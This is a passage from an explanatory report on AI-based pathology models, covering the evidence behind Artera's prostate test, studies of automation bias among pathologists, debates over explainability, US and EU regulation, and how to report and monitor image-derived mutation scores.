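The paper describes the two statisticians who ran the test as independent, but lists both as working for Artera. They received the model only after the team had finalized it, which is an important safeguard. Much of the later evidence also depends on the same trial, RTOG 9408. For example, *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* (2026) finds that using the model would save money and slightly improve health, but its simulation uses outcomes from that trial.

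A second Artera model predicts which men at high risk benefit from 28 months of hormone therapy instead of 4. AUANews' *ASCO 2023 Recap* reports an interaction P value of 0.04 in another randomized trial, RTOG 9202. This supports the general approach, although the model and treatment decision are different.

### What regulators have authorized and what doctors use

Artera's products have confusingly similar names. The FDA authorized ArteraAI Prostate only for prognosis, not for predicting who will benefit from hormone therapy. The ArteraAI Prostate Test, which combines the slide with clinical data, includes that prediction. Artera sells it in the United States as a laboratory-developed test, a category that laboratories can generally offer without FDA authorization. A doctor who knows that ArteraAI Prostate has FDA authorization could easily assume that this covers the hormone therapy result.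 Artera's prostate and breast cancer tests also have CE marking, which allows their sale in Europe.

The test already changes treatment in places that use it. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 men in an Australian study. The number of men who, with their doctors, had decided on hormone therapy fell from 74 before the test to 25 after it. The study had no control group, and Artera was a partner in it. It also has no results yet on metastasis or survival, so it doesn't show whether they were right to act on the test.

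Only 15 percent of the Australian men had a positive result, compared with 34 percent in RTOG 9408. The reason is unclear, but a different mix of risk groups doesn't seem to explain it, because the share was nearly the same in the lower and higher intermediate-risk groups in Australia. The difference could reflect real changes in which men doctors diagnose and treat, or it could come from how laboratories prepare or scan the slides, in which case some men may be getting the wrong result. Restaining and rescanning the same Australian biopsies and running the model on them again would help distinguish between these explanations.

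Of the 30 men with a positive result, 17 did not receive hormone therapy. Most had a low predicted risk of metastasis, with a median of 2.5 percent over ten years. Even if the therapy reduced that risk by two-thirds, it would prevent metastasis in fewer than 2 of 100 such men, so declining it could be sensible.

Radiation doses have also risen since RTOG 9408, and Wegener and colleagues note that hormone therapy may add less at modern doses. Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026) reports that a US registry of men who receive the ArteraAI test enrolled its first patient in August 2026. A registry can track patients' outcomes, but it can't replace an interaction test because it doesn't assign treatment at random.

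Older trials with higher radiation doses offer a quicker way to test whether the interaction holds at those doses. The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) describes such an analysis for Decipher, a test that measures gene activity in the tumor. The researchers used RTOG 0815, which randomly assigned men to high-dose radiation with or without short-term hormone therapy. If enough biopsy slides from that trial are still available, researchers could run the ArteraAI model on them to do the same test.

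## Acting on a prediction whose basis the pathologist cannot confirm

Even a model that has done well in independent tests will be wrong about some patients, and its average accuracy doesn't show which ones. The usual safeguard is to have a pathologist review each result before it reaches the patient's doctor. How much this helps depends on the model's output.

Paige Prostate, a cancer-detection program that the FDA authorized in 2021, marks the place on a prostate biopsy where cancer is most likely. The pathologist looks there and decides whether the cells are malignant. A model such as EAGLE reports a score for an EGFR mutation, and a pathologist could study the same tumor closely without finding anything that confirms or refutes the score.

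### What a reviewer can add

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 tumors as mutated or unmutated and gets 900 right. A pathologist who can't see the mutation overrides 100 of the results because they seem odd. If those results are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, overriding them makes about 90 right results wrong and 10 wrong results right, so the number of correct results falls from 900 to about 820. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden results were wrong, which is more than five times this model's average error rate of 10%.

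A pathologist who approves every result avoids that damage but adds only a signature, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

Reviewers can judge a prediction better if they have other information. They may know that the sample is mostly blood, that it came from a bone metastasis, or that the laboratory has just changed its stain. An earlier test may have found a KRAS mutation, which rarely occurs together with an EGFR mutation. Such facts help reviewers identify results that are less likely to be right, though they don't show how the model reached its score.

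### Following advice that pathologists could check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without examining it critically. Most experiments with pathologists have used tasks in which the evidence is visible, so they probably tested human review under the conditions where it works best.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images from routine slides. Laboratories need this figure because a DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor. The participants first worked unaided, then repeated the task after a two-week break with estimates from a cell-detection program. These estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. In both rounds, the participants assessed half of the images under time pressure.

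An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the value above or below 25 percent, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. The predictions improved performance overall. But in about 7 percent of the assisted assessments, or roughly 39 of 560, a participant who had answered correctly without help gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

That percentage understates how persuasive wrong advice can be, because the 560 assessments include those in which the program was right. If the program was wrong in 112 of them, for example, and the participants had been right on their own in 80 of those, the 39 reversals would be almost half of the 80. But some reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice. A person whose estimate is close to 25 percent can easily give one on the other side of 25 percent two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without advice.

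Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the wrong estimates less accurate. It also increased anchoring, in which a suggested figure pulls a person's own estimate toward it. Researchers often measure this pull as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees a program's prediction of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the advice is independent and about as accurate as the pathologist. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate. Experienced participants relied on the program less. Participants who were more confident in their assisted answers relied on it more, so confidence after seeing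 the advice is a poor sign of independent judgment.

Advice can also do harm when it agrees with a pathologist who is wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also had 28 experts estimate tumor cell percentages, and found that predictions matching a participant's mistake tended to reinforce it.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues had eight pathologists read 115 slides of laryngeal biopsies with and without a model. When using the model, the pathologists saw its diagnosis, its confidence score and a heatmap. They missed an invasive cancer in 35 of 312 readings with the model, compared with about 54 without it. In five of the assisted readings, however, the pathologist missed a cancer that they had recognized alone. The model had given a wrong diagnosis with a low confidence score in all five, but neither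 the score nor the heatmap prevented the error. Less experienced pathologists made the most serious of these mistakes.

The pathologists did correct the model on all three slides where it mistook a precancerous change for invasive cancer, although two of those predictions had high confidence scores. With so few slides, this could be chance. But false alarms may also be easier to catch than false "benign" results, which give the pathologist nothing to look for and a reason to stop looking.

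A larger randomized crossover trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), also found a net benefit, but pathologists adopted the model's diagnosis in 93 of the 120 readings in which it was wrong. They had been right without the model in only 12 of those 93. In the other 81 they had been wrong without it too, so the model's advice did not replace a correct diagnosis, though it may have discouraged them from looking for one.

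Wrong advice can have a much larger effect when people have learned to trust its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

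In all these experiments, participants could form their own opinion from the image. A pathologist usually has no initial opinion to compare with a mutation score, so the rate of overturned correct answers, which several of these studies report, can't be calculated there.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation works as a safeguard if it leads people to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations had only the first effect. Participants followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

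In a much larger study of skin disease, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The final version appeared in Nature Medicine on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Participants received a prediction either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation from a language model.

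DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the prediction was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with the language model's explanation and by 14.6 percent with the prediction alone. The physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with the prediction alone and by 17.7 percent with the written explanation. Zewe's MIT account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians did best without an explanation, but the difference from the written explanations was not statistically significant. The explanations did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right.

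Xu told MIT that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. A pathologist has a diagnosis in mind for a tumor but usually has no opinion about its mutations. The lay people's results may be the better guide to how pathologists would respond to a mutation score, although the study did not test that task.

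Explanations have helped specialists in some visual tasks. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with detailed explanations than with an ordinary AI system. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5 percent. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation, 31 percent changed for the worse or remained wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88 percent said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with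 explanations.

For visual diagnoses, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice may reduce automation bias. This makes little sense for a mutation the pathologist cannot see. Before revealing the score, a laboratory could instead ask the pathologist to judge whether the sample is suitable for the model.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can rely on a model they don't understand if good studies show that it works. Doctors already do this with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. A convincing mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a treatment helps patients. Certain drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, as doctors expected, but in a 1980s trial they increased deaths.

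The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while the image a model receives depends on the local stain and scanner. Many drugs have also been tested in randomized trials, but most pathology models have not. People who share London's view can reply that these are reasons to test models better and in more hospitals, rather than to demand an explanation. That is right in principle, but the case for using a model then depends on studies that often haven't been done yet.

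A second objection is that even a good study in one group of patients provides little evidence about a model's accuracy in a different group if nobody knows what the model detects. The hypothetical BRAF model that detects only MSI would fail at a clinic with many Lynch syndrome families. Someone who knew what it detected could predict this failure without testing any patients there. Supporters of validation can answer that testing would reveal the same failure. Rakaee and colleagues found EAGLE's lower accuracy in Asian patients without knowing its cause, but only after collecting results from those patients. Knowing what a model detects helps people decide which patients to test the model on before it harms anyone.

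An explanation of one patient's result may not reveal the basis for the prediction. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that such explanations offer false hope, because people have to interpret a heatmap themselves and tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. They recommended thorough validation instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simpler explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, and that any other explanation would be wrong somewhere. She therefore called for models that people can understand directly whenever the stakes are high.

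*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Human experts' accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate too, and scientists learn from simplified models that are not literally true. The paper also cites a study in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on X-rays than an unexplained AI system did. This is good evidence for that task, because a radiologist can check the highlighted area for a lesion. It doesn't show that a heatmap would help a pathologist judge a mutation score.

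Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Pathology offers some support, since the linear models built on 607 named tissue measurements predicted some molecular properties better than image networks did, though others worse. But requiring interpretable models for every important decision would rule out subvisual features until someone had described them. Rudin's supporters could say that this would give researchers a reason to describe the features, as researchers did with the tumor adipose feature, but patients would miss any benefit they could have had in the meantime.

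How much an unconfirmed basis matters depends on what other evidence is available. Doctors can usually order a molecular test for an EGFR mutation, so they have little reason to choose a drug based on an unexplained score. But no laboratory test directly measures whether hormone therapy will help a man with prostate cancer. In that case, a randomized trial can provide good grounds for using a model that nobody can explain, as long as the patients, treatments and slides resemble those in the trial.

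### The recommendations of August 2026

The European Society for Medical Oncology convened a panel of 37 experts, who classed a sound reference standard, good performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as only recommended. Innani and colleagues, who describe the panel's decision in their August 2026 review, don't consider explainability a requirement in every case, but they think it contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the decision is important.

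Their definitions separate several questions that people often combine under "explainability":

| Term | Question | Answer for a typical mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a pathologist follow the model's reasoning directly? | No |
| Explainability | Does faithful evidence accompany the result? | Sometimes, but it may show only a location |
| Transparency | Have the developers disclosed enough to examine and monitor the system? | Depends on the developer |
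| Justifiability | Can the hospital defend using the model? | Yes, if tests support this use in similar patients |
| Contestability | Can pathologists and patients challenge or override the result? | They can override it, but may have no grounds for doing so |

The last row presents a real difficulty. Innani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who overrides a suggested prostate cancer grade, records the disagreement and triggers a review. That pathologist can point to the glands as evidence, but one who disputes a mutation score usually needs another test.

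The review recommends choosing an explanation method to suit the question, reporting at least one gradient-based method and one that alters the image, and noting any differences in the areas they highlight. It also proposes matching the evidence to the risk. A simple heatmap might be enough for sorting slides before a pathologist reads them, while high-risk uses would need several methods and tests at different hospitals.

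Pathologists may benefit most from advice on when to distrust a mutation score. Innani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubtful case. The score may be so close to the cutoff that a small change in the image would reverse the result. The most similar training cases may have conflicting labels. The slide may also resemble nothing in the training data, which software can detect by measuring the distance between embeddings. Hospitals would have to calibrate these distances for their own scanners. They should also check what makes embeddings similar, because some encoders group tissue by laboratory as well as by biology.

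Regulators have not adopted these proposals. According to the review, neither the FDA nor the European system specifies how much explainability evidence is enough.

### What regulators require

US law generally treats software that analyzes medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise doctors, but only if they don't analyze images and the doctor can independently review the basis for their advice, so a program that predicts mutations from slide images doesn't qualify.

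The FDA authorizes a device for a stated use, and the labeling has to describe that use and its limitations. A pathologist doesn't have to be able to confirm every result for a device to be authorized. The FDA authorized ArteraAI Prostate, for example, to estimate ten-year risk, which nobody can verify by looking at the slide. Laboratory-developed tests generally don't need this authorization, but federal laboratory rules require the laboratory to establish their accuracy.

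Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. This requirement is a weak safeguard against missed mutations, because nobody will report an error that no second test has revealed. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that encourages developers to plan how they will monitor performance. A developer can also agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes to a model and the tests each change must pass.

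The European Union's in vitro diagnostics regulation places cancer diagnostics and tests for selecting a particular drug in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent organization has to assess them before sale. The manufacturer must show that what the test measures is associated with the patient's condition, that the test measures it accurately, and that the results are valid in patients. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind the association. The instructions must state the test's purpose, performance and limitations. After sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting performance data and update a safety report every year.

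Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. It doesn't require that these people be able to confirm each result independently. Hospitals could therefore teach pathologists about automation bias and let them override a score, yet give them no basis for deciding when to do so.

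These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is intended for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as diagnostics.

### A high score and too little tissue

Suppose a patient, Maria, has lung adenocarcinoma that has spread. Her biopsy is enough to diagnose the cancer but leaves too little tissue for sequencing. A model gives the slide a high score for an EGFR mutation. The pathologist sees an ordinary adenocarcinoma, without the hobnail-shaped cells that sometimes accompany such mutations.

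The tumor's ordinary appearance is only weak evidence against the score. Suppose 25 percent of similar patients have a mutation, and a score this high is 12 times as common in tumors with a mutation as in tumors without one. The score then raises the odds of a mutation from 1:3 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. If hobnail-shaped cells appear in 30 percent of mutated tumors and 10 percent of the others, their absence multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.90, which lowers the probability only to 76 percent. Even this adjustment may count the same evidence twice, because the score may already reflect the shape of the cells.

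Maria's history could matter more. If she had smoked heavily and only 10 percent of patients like her had a mutation, the same score would give a probability of 57 percent. The probability would be even lower if the model partly detects features typical of nonsmokers' tumors, because the score would then be less informative among smokers.

A blood test is usually the easiest next step. Tumors release DNA into the blood, and a laboratory can search it for EGFR mutations without another biopsy. Some tumors release too little, so these tests miss mutations more often than they falsely report them. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.98, these are the probabilities that Maria has a mutation:

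| | Before the blood test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model's score | 25% | 92% | 9% |
| With the high score | 80% | 99% | 55% |

A positive blood test would usually be enough for her doctor to choose an EGFR drug, and it would also identify the mutation, which the score doesn't do. The score matters most if the blood test is negative. Based on that result alone, the doctor might reasonably stop looking for a mutation, but given the score, a mutation would still be more likely than not, which is a strong reason to repeat the biopsy.

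A second biopsy could provide tissue for sequencing and other tests, but it takes time and can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung. Maria may also be too ill for it. If her treatment is urgent, her doctor could arrange the blood test and the biopsy at the same time.

It is right not to act on the score if the model has not been tested on this kind of sample or if the slide has severe artifacts. But her mutation status would be unknown, not negative, and the blood test would still make sense.

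Starting an EGFR drug on the score alone would be hard to justify while these tests are available. At a probability of 80 percent, one in five such patients would receive a drug aimed at a mutation they didn't have. Others would have a mutation that needs a different drug. Immunotherapy often works poorly against EGFR-mutated lung cancer, and an EGFR drug given soon afterward can cause serious lung inflammation. So if Maria needs treatment before the test result arrives, her doctor could start chemotherapy and hold back immunotherapy until then.

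The pathology report should not list the score as "EGFR: positive", because a busy doctor could mistake it for a laboratory result. A clearer entry would be:

*EGFR status unknown: too little tissue for sequencing. Image model estimate: high. This is not a molecular test result. Do not choose treatment from this estimate alone. Recommend a blood test and, if it is negative, consider another biopsy.*

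The report should also name the model and its version, and give its PPV in similar patients if anyone has measured it. The pathologist can state that the sample was suitable for the model and that the tissue neither confirmed nor ruled out a mutation. Writing "Reviewed and agreed" would wrongly imply that the pathologist had confirmed the prediction.

### Triage and replacement

The harm from an error depends on what happens after the model gives its result. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 patients have a mutation and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. It misses 25 mutations and gives 75 false positives. The consequences differ by use:

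| Use of the model | 25 missed mutations | 75 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whose tumor to sequence first | Patients wait longer for the right drug | Patients get their sequencing results sooner than necessary |
| Sequence only tumors with a positive result | Patients may never receive the right drug | Sequencing corrects the error |
| Replace sequencing completely | Patients may never receive the right drug | Patients may receive the wrong drug |

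Under the middle option, which a hospital might call triage, the model replaces the test for everyone with a negative model result. This use therefore requires evidence that the model's negative results are reliable enough to replace the test.

### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that lets patients with negative scores skip sequencing can keep checking the model by sequencing tumors from a random sample of those patients. The sample has to be random because tumors that a doctor sends for sequencing out of suspicion don't represent the rest.

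Suppose the model normally has an NPV of 0.97, and the hospital sequences 100 tumors that the model classified as negative each year. The hospital should find about three missed mutations. Investigating whenever it finds seven or more would cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of years. If the NPV drops to 0.92, the hospital has a 70 percent chance of noticing within a year. But if only 5 percent of the patients belong to a group in which the model works badly, the sample will contain about five of their tumors, which is too few to reveal the problem. The hospital would have to sequence more tumors from that group.

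Without sequencing, a laboratory can still track the share of positive results and investigate a sudden change, which might come from a new stain or a real change in the patients. To help find the cause, technicians can rescan a fixed set of slides every month and rerun the model. Any change in those scores must come from the scanner or software. Technicians can also stain new slices from stored tissue blocks to reveal problems with the stain.

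These checks matter even more for a ten-year risk score, because a hospital that starts using one in 2026 can't compare the scores with its own patients' ten-year outcomes until 2036.
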